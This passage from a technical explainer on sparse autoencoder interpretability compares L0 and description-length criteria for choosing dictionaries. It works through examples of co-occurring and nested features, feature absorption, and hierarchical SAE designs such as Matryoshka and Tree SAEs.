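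The commenter who asked the team whether different SAEs might be best at different tolerances framed the question in terms of rate-distortion curves, which show how much error remains when the sender uses a given number of bits. The sender can trace the curve for one trained SAE by rounding the values more or less coarsely. If one SAE's curve lies below another's everywhere, it is better at any tolerance. The commenter suspected that the curves cross, in which case the better SAE depends on the tolerance and researchers need a convention for choosing an acceptable error.

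It is easy to construct a case. Rounding finely can't bring the error below what the SAE leaves with exact values. Suppose SAE A has 4,096 latents, with 8 active and a lowest possible error of 0.014, while SAE B has 1,024 latents, with 25 active and a lowest possible error of 0.008. At a tolerance of 0.015, A can qualify with 5 bits per value, for a total of

$$8 \times (12 + 5) = 136 \text{ bits}$$

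B needs 250 bits just to name its active latents. At a tolerance of 0.010, however, A's error is too high at every precision, so B is the only option. Curves cross like this whenever one SAE needs fewer bits at a coarse precision and the other can reach a lower error.

The commenter thought crossings might be useful because one SAE could supply a rough description and another the details. The team preferred to look for a single SAE, perhaps with a hierarchy inside it, and suspected that people want several levels of detail partly because they have come to accept undesirable feature splitting. But preferring a single SAE does not determine which tolerance to use, and the team left the relation between the tolerance and the best settings to future work.

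Charging for the residual makes the choice less sensitive to the tolerance. *Structuring Sparsity* does this when it compares dictionaries for an image model. An inaccurate SAE then has to pay for its errors but stays in the competition. Suppose the receiver wants a final error of $\delta$ in each of $n$ numbers, and SAEs A and B leave residuals with variances $r_A$ and $r_B$, both larger than $\delta$. By the formula for normally distributed numbers, A's total exceeds B's by

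$$\text{code}_A - \text{code}_B + \frac{n}{2} \log_2 \frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

and $\delta$ has dropped out. Under these assumptions, a stricter tolerance adds the same number of bits to both.

The drawback is that the criterion gives accuracy a lot of weight. For a GPT-2 activation with 768 numbers, leaving 10% of the variance unexplained instead of 7% adds 198 bits, as many as nine active latents in the layer-8 SAE. The criterion would favor using up to nine more latents to avoid those bits, even if the residual were noise that nobody wanted to explain. This may partly explain why dense dictionaries did so well in Anthropic's 2023 comparison. A fixed tolerance is more arbitrary, but it lets the researcher decide that some of the error isn't worth explaining.

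### Attempts on language models

No one appears to have published a replication of the digits experiment on a language model by October 2026. Existing dictionaries usually differ in error as well as width, so they are not a direct substitute. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the L0 and error for two SAEs trained on GPT-2 and two on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The last column below adds the simple bound, calculated with 7 bits per value.

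| Model | Width | L0 | Mean squared error | Bits from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| GPT-2 | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 43.4 | 1.72 | 911 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 41.5 | 1.59 | 913 |

For GPT-2, the wider dictionary takes 111 more bits and has an 18% lower error. Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure would choose the narrow one at a loose tolerance and the wide one at a strict tolerance. If the description length includes the residual, the lower error saves about 113 bits and the two practically tie. For Gemma, the wider dictionary reduces the error by 8% with almost no extra bits, so the procedure would choose it unless the tolerance is loose enough to admit both. Part of its advantage may come from latents that the smaller dictionary lacks. These comparisons are crude because the bound ignores how unevenly latents fire, and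 two widths per model are too few to locate a minimum.

To avoid a full sweep, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose adding an entropy term to the training loss. Work on dictionary learning for images has tried something similar, with a penalty for every direction in use. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) minimises

$$\|X - DR\|_F^2 + \lambda_1 \|R\|_1 + \sum_k \|r_k\|_\infty$$

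where $X$ is the data, $D$ the dictionary and $R$ the matrix of values. The first two terms are the familiar error and L1 penalty. In the last, $r_k$ holds the values of direction $k$ across the whole dataset, and the penalty is the largest of them in size. A direction therefore pays once for being available, much as it does when its bits are spread over a dataset, and training can set it to zero everywhere if it isn't worth the charge. The paper interprets the three terms as the lengths of codes for the residual, the values and the dictionary.

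An earlier paper, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025), tested this kind of penalty on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Compared with an L1 penalty, it gave a lower error in the sparser settings and concentrated activity on fewer directions. The paper concludes from this that the description became shorter, which is plausible, but using fewer directions shortens only part of the description. Researchers must also still choose the penalty's weight relative to the error, and that weight determines how many directions remain in use.

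### Counting effective features

Entropy can also be used to count features after training. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's activation over a dataset and divide by the sum for all latents, which gives the latent's share $p_i$. The number of effective features is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four latents with equal shares of the activation count as four features. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. This entropy measures how evenly activation is spread across the dictionary, not how many bits are needed to transmit the latents.

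If the count stops growing as the dictionary widens, the level it reaches might indicate how many features there are to find. Bereska and colleagues tested this on networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three parity tasks (deciding whether a string of four bits contains an odd number of ones). They varied the dictionary from 32 to 1,024 latents. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off, although at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. At 0.01, the count kept growing over the whole range, which they attribute to feature splitting.

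The formula does not prevent latents from splitting. If every latent splits into two that share its activation equally, $F$ doubles. L1 does not directly prevent this either, because two latents that take turns firing have the same total size as the one they replace. The plateau is therefore encouraging, but it was observed in one small network and might not appear in a larger one.

The team also applied the count to Pythia-70M, a small language model, but used existing SAEs and did not vary their width. In one layer, about 21,000 latents fired. The corresponding number of effective features is 5,600 in the paper's text but 10,000 in a figure caption. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the count only to compare networks under identical SAE settings, because it shifts with dictionary size, so it is unsuitable for choosing that size.

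For future work, they suggest counting only latents that separate from one another as the dictionary widens, and treating latents that always fire together as pieces of one feature. This would catch some kinds of redundancy but miss the splitting of the letter "P" into latents for different contexts, since those latents rarely fire together.

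## Two features that occur together and the choice to add a third latent

Features that often, but not always, occur together are a harder case than exact duplicates. An SAE can keep one latent for each feature, or add a third for when both are present. Ayonrinde and colleagues use the smallest possible version of this choice to show that L0 and description length can rank the two options differently.

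Suppose a network represents two features, A (legal language, for example) and B (French), each either present or absent. A adds the direction $v_A$ to the activation and B adds $v_B$, so only four activations can occur: zero, $v_A$, $v_B$ and $v_A + v_B$.

### Two latents or three

The first dictionary has one latent per feature, and a French contract activates both latents. The second has three latents that never fire together: "A only" with direction $v_A$, "B only" with direction $v_B$, and "both" with direction $v_A + v_B$. Each dictionary reconstructs all four activations exactly, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them.

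An ordinary encoder can compute the three exclusive latents. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the latents are

$$\max(0,\, a - b), \qquad \max(0,\, b - a), \qquad \max(0,\, a + b - 1)$$

and each equals 1 in just one of the four cases.

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two features and $p_{AB}$ the probability that both are present. With two latents, L0 is $p_A + p_B$. With three, "A only" fires with probability $p_A - p_{AB}$ and "B only" with probability $p_B - p_{AB}$, so

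$$L_0 = (p_A - p_{AB}) + (p_B - p_{AB}) + p_{AB} = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

Adding a third latent for the combination lowers L0 if the two features ever occur together, even if they are unrelated. L1 also falls, as it did for the merged latent in the three-neuron example.

The description lengths are

$$DL_2 = H(p_A) + H(p_B)$$

$$DL_3 = H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $p$. When each feature is present on 10% of tokens, the comparison comes out as follows.

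| $p_{AB}$ | Correlation | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 0.0246 (break-even) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Description length therefore favours two latents when the features are independent or weakly correlated, and three when the correlation exceeds about 0.16. L0 favours three in every row.

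### The threshold for rare features

A feature present on 10% of tokens is very common by SAE standards, and the threshold falls quickly as features become rarer.

| Each feature present on | Both present by chance | Both present at break-even | Correlation at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of tokens | 9% | 17.3% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1% | 2.46% | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.027% | 0.017 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.00027% | 0.0017 |

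If two rare features each have probability $p$ and coincide with probability $x$, adding a "both" latent adds about $x(\log_2 \tfrac{1}{x} + \log_2 e)$ bits. The other two latents then fire less often, which saves about $2x \log_2 \tfrac{1}{p}$ bits. These amounts are equal when $x = e\,p^2$, so three latents give a shorter description than two when the features coincide more than about 2.7 times as often as they would if they were independent.

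Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that minimising description length can limit undesirable splitting, which is true of the common features in the first table. But most latents in a well-trained SAE are much rarer. Words and topics cluster so strongly in real text that many pairs of these rarer latents must occur together far more often than the threshold of 2.7 times chance. For those pairs, adding a third latent reduces description length as well as L0.

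Counting the bits for the dictionary would discourage adding a third latent more strongly. If two features are each present on 0.1% of tokens and occur together ten times as often as chance predicts, the third latent saves only about 0.000019 bits per token, while its direction takes 5,376 bits in GPT-2 at the precision used earlier. It would take about 280 million tokens for the savings to offset those bits. Leaving the decoder out of the calculation removes this reason not to add the latent.

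The toy model also ignores the latents' activation values. If each active latent needs 7 bits for its value, the description grows by 7 × L0 bits, which brings back L0's preference for splitting. Suppose A and B occur independently on 10% of tokens each, but their values are always in the same proportion when they occur together. The "both" latent then needs only one value, while the two-latent code needs two. This saves 0.07 bits per token, more than the 0.016 bits by which the three-latent code was longer in the first table.

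If the proportions of the two features vary, a single "both" direction can't reconstruct every case. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) argues that an SAE may then learn several combined latents, one for each common proportion.

### What separate coding adds

Both dictionaries convey which of the four states the activation is in. A sender who coded all the latents jointly would therefore need only the entropy of those four states with either dictionary. That entropy is 0.938 bits when the features are independent and 0.848 bits when $p_{AB}$ is 0.05.

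The preference appears only because the sender codes each latent separately. When the features are independent, this wastes no bits with two latents and 0.016 bits with three. When $p_{AB}$ is 0.05, it wastes 0.090 bits with two latents and 0.012 with three. The three-latent dictionary always wastes some bits because its latents are mutually exclusive, and therefore dependent. If "both" has fired, the receiver can already infer that "A only" has not, but the sender still uses bits to report it.

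Since the joint entropy is the same for both dictionaries, the comparison rests entirely on this surplus, which comes from dependence between the latents.

In the early 1990s, Hinton and Zemel noted in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* that coding groups of hidden units separately overestimates the description length. They thought this surplus was a useful training signal because it pushes a network towards units that are approximately independent.

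One of their examples resembles the choice between parts and combinations. The data were 200 small images of curves, each drawn through control points at random heights. A network with four groups of six units, one active in each group, needed about 7 bits for the code and 18 for the residual. A network with a single group of 24 units, one of them active, needed 4 bits for the code but 36 for the residual. Choosing by L0 alone would favor the second network, which has one active unit instead of four. The first network had learned the height of each segment of the curve, and its 24 units could combine in 1,296 ways. But the heights were random, which is the case where separate coding wastes the fewest bits.

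### The case for reading latents one at a time

Ayonrinde and colleagues defend independent additivity by pointing to how people use SAEs. To interpret a latent, a researcher usually looks at the inputs on which it is most active and doesn't check the other latents. Someone who changes one latent to steer a network also wants to predict the effect without knowing how active the others are.

Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) observe in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* that when the variables in a representation are independent, their individual probabilities are enough to calculate how often any logical combination of them occurs. A reader who knows only that A and B are each present on 10% of tokens will expect to see both on 1%, which is correct if the features are independent. If both are in fact present on 5% of tokens ($p_{AB} = 0.05$), that estimate is too low by a factor of five,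 and the surplus of 0.090 bits is the average number of extra bits per token needed when coding with it.

The same reader would also be wrong with three latents, expecting "A only" and "both" to coincide on 0.25% of tokens when they never do. But mistakes of this kind amount to only 0.012 bits in total. On this view, the criterion selects the dictionary that least misleads someone who ignores interactions, which seems a better justification for it than brevity.

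### The case against

The criterion still measures dependence between the features, which is partly a property of the text. For the same network, it might select three latents in a collection where most contracts are French and two in another collection. Determining whether the network itself treats French contracts as something distinct requires experiments that alter its activations.

The three-latent dictionary also makes it harder for people to interpret each latent alone, which the bit count doesn't measure. "A only" means "A without B", but a researcher who looks at its strongest examples will see legal text and may not notice that none of it is French. To find out whether an input contains legal language, the researcher must check two latents. To remove legal language, the researcher must switch off "A only" for an English contract but replace "both" with "B only" for a French one.

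Both dictionaries pass Ayonrinde and colleagues' test of independent additivity, as any ordinary SAE does. The test concerns how a latent affects the reconstruction, so passing it doesn't guarantee that a person can tell from one latent what the input contained.

Coding each latent separately may also ignore correlations that a reader could use. Nobody can study millions of pairs of latents, but a reader can remember that two particular latents often fire together. A code that included a few such correlations would get close to 0.848 bits with either dictionary, which would remove most of the reason to prefer three latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow something like this for nested concepts such as animals and birds, where the code for one latent can depend on another.

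### Whether a reader would want the combined latent

People sometimes turn things that occur together into units. In *Statistically defined visual chunks engage object-based attention*, observers learned, without being told, which abstract shapes reliably appeared together. The learned groups then produced the same perceptual effects as objects with visible boundaries. For example, the first experiment tested whether observers were better at detecting a pair of letters within one group than across two.

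But raw frequency may be the wrong cue. Endress (2024), in *Transitional probabilities outweigh frequency of occurrence in statistical learning*, showed people scenes made of three-shape patterns and then asked which of two patterns looked more familiar. Some test patterns had never appeared, but their shapes were as strongly associated with one another as those in the patterns that had. Conditional probability (how likely one shape is given another) influenced people's choices more than how often a pattern had appeared. Endress thinks such findings suggest that people may learn associations between elements without storing the whole as a unit.

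Expressed as a conditional probability, the threshold is very different from the one in the toy model. When each feature is present on 10% of tokens, a third latent breaks even if B accompanies A about a quarter of the time. When each is present on 0.1% of tokens, it breaks even at only 0.27%. Few people would regard French contracts as a natural unit if only one legal text in 370 were French, yet the formula would already justify a separate latent. Evidence on memory for shapes is only a loose guide to how researchers read latents, but it does not support a threshold that low.

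Perhaps a better test for adding a third latent is whether the combination means more than its parts. A latent for "guinea pig" conveys something that separate latents for "guinea" and "pig" do not, while one for "salt and pepper" mostly repeats them. The words in each phrase occur together far more often than chance, so a third latent may save bits in both cases. In the toy model, the combined latent can't add any meaning, because its direction is exactly $v_A + v_B$. If the network represented the combination as something more, the activation would contain a component outside that sum, and two latents would no longer reconstruct it exactly.

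Whether to add a third latent also depends on what the reader wants to do. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concludes that his early view of the brain as recoding its input for economy overemphasised compression, and that the best code depends enormously on its use. If many elements are active at once and none is reserved for a given combination, it is hard to count how often that combination occurs. A latent for French contracts therefore helps someone who wants to count them, but someone studying how the network represents French would rather not have to look for it in several latents.

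In practice, the extra latents may not mean anything to a reader. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied a task in which a language model must track two names. The SAEs split one relevant binary attribute, the order of the names, into ten or more latents, which fired on small, mostly separate groups of examples with no clear meaning. Similar latents appeared with different random seeds and training data, so randomness in training doesn't fully explain them. The paper cautions that the split need not be a failure, since the attribute may not belong to the best sparse description of the network.

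As with the letter "P", this kind of split leaves L0 unchanged but lengthens the description. If ten mutually exclusive latents that each fire on 5% of examples replace one latent that fires on half of the examples, encoding the on-or-off states takes 2.86 bits instead of 1.

### When the third latent displaces another

So far the third latent has taken nothing away from the rest of the dictionary. If the width is fixed, it occupies a place that another feature could have used. (A fixed limit on active latents creates a separate problem, since *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is set too low.)

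Till describes an SAE with room for three latents and a network with three features, of which A and B are common and C is rare. It can represent all three, or it can use the third latent for A and B together and leave C out. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and of length one, A and B are present on 10% of tokens and coincide on 5%, and each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss. If C is present on 0.5% of tokens, the loss is

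$$0.1 \times 0.205 = 0.0205$$

for a dictionary with C, and

$$0.005 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.0200$$

for one with the combination. The SAE therefore does better by ignoring C altogether. The balance tips back when C is present on more than about 0.56% of tokens. A researcher who saw only the finished dictionary would find three latents that each seemed to have a reasonable interpretation, and no sign that anything was missing.

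In the forum version of their paper, Ayonrinde and colleagues expect description length to set a stricter condition for the combined latent when width is fixed. A new feature reduces the error, while a combination only shortens the description, so the combination has to save enough bits to make up for the error the new feature would have removed. This works if there is an exchange rate between error and bits, but their selection procedure uses a fixed error tolerance instead. In the example, omitting C leaves an error of about 0.005. If the tolerance is below that, only the dictionary with C qualifies, however strongly A and B are correlated. If the tolerance is above it, both dictionaries qualify, and the one with the combination wins because it needs 0.859 bits rather than 0.983. A rare feature is therefore guaranteed a latent only if omitting it would push the error above the tolerance.

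A wider dictionary would have room for C, but Till warns that the SAE might use the extra latents for further combinations of A and B. He proposes a penalty on similar directions, which would discourage the "both" direction because it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of $v_A$ and $v_B$. A commenter tried a variant on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with L0 at about 18 instead of 17, but the comment doesn't show whether any combined latents had disappeared. Till also acknowledges that too strong a penalty could make it harder to find real features whose directions happen to be similar.

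## Broad and narrow concepts: animals and birds, words and first letters

Legal language and French sometimes occur together, but other concepts are nested. Every bird is an animal, so the concept "bird" never appears without the concept "animal". Ayonrinde and colleagues use this pair to argue that dictionaries should be hierarchical. Here too, L0 and description length lead to different choices.

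### Exclusive latents or a parent and a child

They argue that a conventional SAE would learn one latent for "bird" and another for "other animal", and the two would never fire together. The direction of the "bird" latent would then have to include whatever birds share with all other animals. The alternative is a parent latent for "animal", which also fires on birds, and a child latent for "bird", which adds what sets birds apart. The sender first transmits whether "animal" is on, and transmits whether "bird" is on only if "animal" is.

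Suppose 20% of tokens concern an animal and 5% concern a bird, so that $p_A = 0.2$ and $p_B = 0.05$. The two description lengths are

$$DL_{\text{exclusive}} = H(p_A - p_B) + H(p_B) = H(0.15) + H(0.05) = 0.896$$

$$DL_{\text{hierarchy}} = H(p_A) + p_A\, H\!\left(\frac{p_B}{p_A}\right) = H(0.2) + 0.2 \times H(0.25) = 0.884$$

| Latents | Code | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "other animal" | Each sent separately | 0.20 | 0.896 |
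| "Animal" and "bird" | "Bird" sent only if "animal" is on | 0.25 | 0.884 |
| "Animal" and "bird" | Each sent separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |

L0 favours the exclusive pair because a bird activates one latent instead of two. Description length favours the hierarchy by 0.012 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print the hierarchy's L0 as $p_A + p_{B|A}$, which would be 0.45 here. But $p_{B|A}$ is the share of animals that are birds, and animals make up only a fifth of the tokens. The child therefore adds $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, and the correct formula is $p_A + p_B$.)

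The last row of the table is the most relevant to existing SAEs. If every latent is transmitted separately, as in the formula that Ayonrinde and colleagues use to compare ordinary SAEs, the parent and child take 1.008 bits, and the exclusive pair is better on both criteria. The same is true whenever the parent is on less than half the time. The parent and child have the shorter description only if the code makes use of the hierarchy.

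### What the shorter code depends on

With that code, the hierarchy is never longer than the exclusive pair. This follows from the chain rule of entropy, by which the cost of two variables is the cost of the first plus the cost of the second once the first is known:

$$H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B \mid A)$$

When "animal" is off, "bird" must be off, so coding it takes no bits. When "animal" is on, coding "bird" takes $H(p_B / p_A)$ bits. The hierarchical code therefore takes exactly the joint entropy of the three possible states: no animal, a bird, or another animal. The exclusive latents describe the same three states, so coding them separately takes at least the joint entropy, and more unless one of them never fires.

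The exclusive pair could also reach 0.884 bits if the sender skipped "other animal" whenever "bird" was on. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow this shortcut for trees because each child has a single path to its root, so a person can take in a whole tree as one feature with several dimensions. They expect such trees to be shallow. Their claim about what a person can take in is reasonable, but it is an assumption behind the bit count, which can't confirm it.

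The guarantee also covers only one child. Suppose "fish" is on for another 5% of tokens, never together with "bird". Three exclusive latents then need 1.042 bits. A tree that sends "bird" and "fish" separately whenever "animal" is on needs slightly more, 1.046 bits, because it uses bits to encode that a bird is not a fish. To be sure of the shorter code, the sender has to treat the children as a single choice (bird, fish or neither), which lowers the total to 1.022 bits.

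For rarer concepts, the advantage almost disappears. If animals appear on 1% of tokens and a quarter of them are birds, the hierarchy saves 0.00003 bits out of 0.089. As with legal language and French, counting the bits for activation values can reverse the result. In the first example, at 7 bits per value, the hierarchy's extra active latent adds 0.35 bits per token, about thirty times what the hierarchy saves. The second value is still needed if "animal" and "bird" vary in strength independently.

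### The "S" latent that missed "short"

As with the latent for legal text without French, a researcher could easily mistake "other animal" for a general "animal" latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found latents like this in language models and named the problem feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent fires instead.

"A is for Absorption" tests SAEs on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the whole activation) and looked for the SAE latent that best matched it. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and each had about 16,000 or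 65,000 latents. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did.

One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. But it didn't fire on the word "short", and a latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The second latent's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied roughly the same amount of that direction.

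Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model relied on this. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other latent. If they removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction beforehand, switching it off no longer had this effect. So the model still used the fact that "short" begins with S, but the SAE had moved that fact into the latent for the word.

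To measure how common this is, they count a case of absorption when

1. the probe correctly identifies the letter but all the SAE's main latents for that letter are off;
2. the latent with the largest effect on the model's answer has a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe; and
3. its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0 (in the units of the model's raw output scores).

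The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. It probably understates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents share the role or where the main latent fires weakly. It also can't be used beyond layer 17 in this model, because by then the model has copied the spelling information to a later token, so changing the original word no longer affects the answer.

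Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, several hundred in all, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. A researcher can find and combine the latents in a harmless split, such as one SAE's separate latents for capital and lowercase "L". Absorption instead scatters exceptions across word-specific latents, and nothing in the main latent indicates where they are.

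A small simulation by Chanin and colleagues suggested the cause. They trained an SAE with four latents on data with four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one rare feature could appear only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs containing both, and the rare feature's latent encoded both directions. The same pattern appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty.

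They also proved that absorption pays. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). For the animals, the reconstruction is exact at every $\delta$, while the L1 penalty is proportional to

$$0.05\,(2 - \delta) + 0.15$$

which falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the same figures as L0 in the table. The proof lets the "bird" direction grow longer as it absorbs "animal". If every direction has to keep length one, as in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, the latent has to fire more strongly to compensate, and L1 falls only to about 0.22. Absorption still pays, just less.

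Absorption becomes partial when the features vary in strength. In another simulation, when both features were present at full strength, the common feature's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, adding to what the absorbing latent already supplied. When the common feature's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent didn't fire. Absorption also weakened, but persisted, when the rare feature appeared without the common one 5% of the time.

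### Why a sparse dictionary won't keep nested latents

Chanin and colleagues' proof covers perpendicular features that are always equally strong. Dorrell (2026) reaches the result more generally in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, without assuming how the data arose. For the standard loss with an L1 penalty, he derives a condition that every pair of latents must meet if no small change can lower the loss.

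Each latent is first rescaled so that "off" is −1 and its average is 0. For each input on which a given latent is off, the values of the other latents form a point. The condition concerns the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For two latents whose directions have cosine similarity $\cos\theta$, the value $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range that one latent covers while the other is off.

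Exclusive latents meet this condition easily. While "bird" is off, "other animal" is sometimes off and sometimes on. It averages 0.15, so rescaling turns "off" into −1 and "on" into $(1 - 0.15)/0.15 = 5.67$. This range includes every possible value of $-\cos\theta$, which lies between −1 and 1. Swapping the two latents gives a range from −1 to 19.

A parent and child, such as "animal" and "bird", fail this condition. "Bird" is always off when "animal" is off, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents must have the same direction. At any other angle, some small change to the dictionary lowers the loss, and training will tend to find it. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a latent that fires only when another one does.

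The SAE can make its latents mutually exclusive in two ways. In feature splitting, it replaces the "animal" latent with one latent for each kind of animal. In absorption, it keeps a general "animal" latent that stays off for the kinds that have their own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

He tested the condition on one of Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, again at layer 8. The 3,700 latents that fired often enough to check formed about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition. He did find violations when he ran the same SAE on text unlike its training data. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loanwords fired so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The loss would remove nested latents whether or not the language model has hierarchies, so the absence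 of hierarchies in an ordinary SAE is not evidence that the model lacks them.

The theory also predicts where splitting ends as the dictionary widens. As in the three-neuron example, merging the latents that are active on an input lowers L1. With enough latents available, the best dictionary under L1 therefore has one latent for each direction from the fixed offset in which data lie. Inputs close enough to the offset need no latent, and the threshold depends on the size of the penalty. For varied data, L1, the penalty researchers use in practice, thus leads to nearly the same lookup table as L0.

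Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe an ideal SAE that finds the best latents for every input. Real encoders may not find them, and other training methods have different optima.

### When one parent replaces several children

Nested concepts can also merge in the opposite direction, with one broad latent replacing several narrow ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, and point out that researchers use the word for at least three different things. They consider inputs on which $k$ children are active at once. Each child adds the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of its own, with length $\alpha$. Coding the children exactly takes $k$ latents. Coding only the parent takes one latent, but loses $\alpha^2 k$ in squared error. If each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, the parent alone is cheaper when

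$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With three active children and $\alpha^2 = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.3. With one active child there is no threshold, because using the parent takes just as many latents and gives a larger error. An SAE therefore gains nothing by dropping the individual species when a text mentions one animal at a time, as long as the dictionary has room for them.

The formula matched 30 simulated settings to within 15%, but that check compared the two costs directly, so it mostly confirmed the algebra. SAEs trained on such data switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the small language model Pythia-160m, the strength of the parent directions across noun families followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11 on held-out families. Zhang and colleagues adopted this family-level measure after family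 size dominated their preregistered measure, which was based on single latents. Adding parent or child directions to the model's activations also had similar effects on its output, so the experiment supports a shared family subspace more than a distinct "animal" latent.

### Dictionaries with the hierarchy built in

If the loss removes nested latents, one can change the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another. Their main SAE has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

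This penalizes absorption. Suppose "animal" belongs to the smallest dictionary and "bird" to a larger one, and their directions are perpendicular and of length one. If "animal" stays off for birds, the smallest dictionary reconstructs no part of them, and its squared error on each bird is 2. If "animal" fires, the error is 1. Absorption would therefore add 0.05 to the smallest dictionary's average error, which outweighs the benefit of having fewer active features unless the sparsity penalty is high.

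At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with a BatchTopK SAE of the same width, both with an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by nine-tenths, so wide dictionaries do not inevitably cause it. The 2024 study had left that question open. Training took about 50% longer. Reconstruction was less accurate, but at higher L0 the language model's predictions were about as good with either SAE. A language model also used written explanations of the latents to predict when they would fire, and it did about equally well for both SAEs.

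The hierarchy depends on how the five errors are weighted. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries less weight, predictions improved to the level of the BatchTopK SAE in a shorter training run, but absorption got worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

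A Matryoshka SAE encourages general latents but doesn't link any child to a parent. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns a parent to each latent below the top layer, and the latent can fire only if its parent does. The code for animals and birds requires this structure. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper layers must reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. During training, the method periodically moves inactive children to parents that need more of them.

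On GPT-2, with 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs. They reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka SAEs and TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents per input. Their main drawback was having many dead latents, which Cao and colleagues blame on the rigid tree. Cao and colleagues also tested the design from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which selects latents one after another by matching pursuit. It had the best reconstruction, but did worse than a TopK SAE on both absorption and splitting.

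None of these architecture papers measured description length, although Cao and colleagues cite *Interpretability as Compression*. By a rough calculation, the savings could be large. Suppose a tree has 24,000 latents, with about 2,700 parents and eight children per parent, and that 24 parents are active, each with one active child. Naming a parent takes 11.4 bits, and choosing one of its children, or none, takes 3.2, for a total of about 350 bits. Naming 48 latents in an ordinary dictionary of the same width takes about 700 bits. Assuming one active child per parent seems reasonable, since Cao and colleagues found that children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time.

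It is less clear whether the Matryoshka SAE's nesting can save enough bits to offset its larger residual. By the formula for normally distributed numbers, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72% adds about 115 bits to the residual of a Gemma activation, which has 2,304 numbers. To offset this, a code that exploits the nesting would have to save about 3 bits on each of the 40 active latents. It might, but any latent can fire without a parent, so the receiver can't rule out as much in advance.

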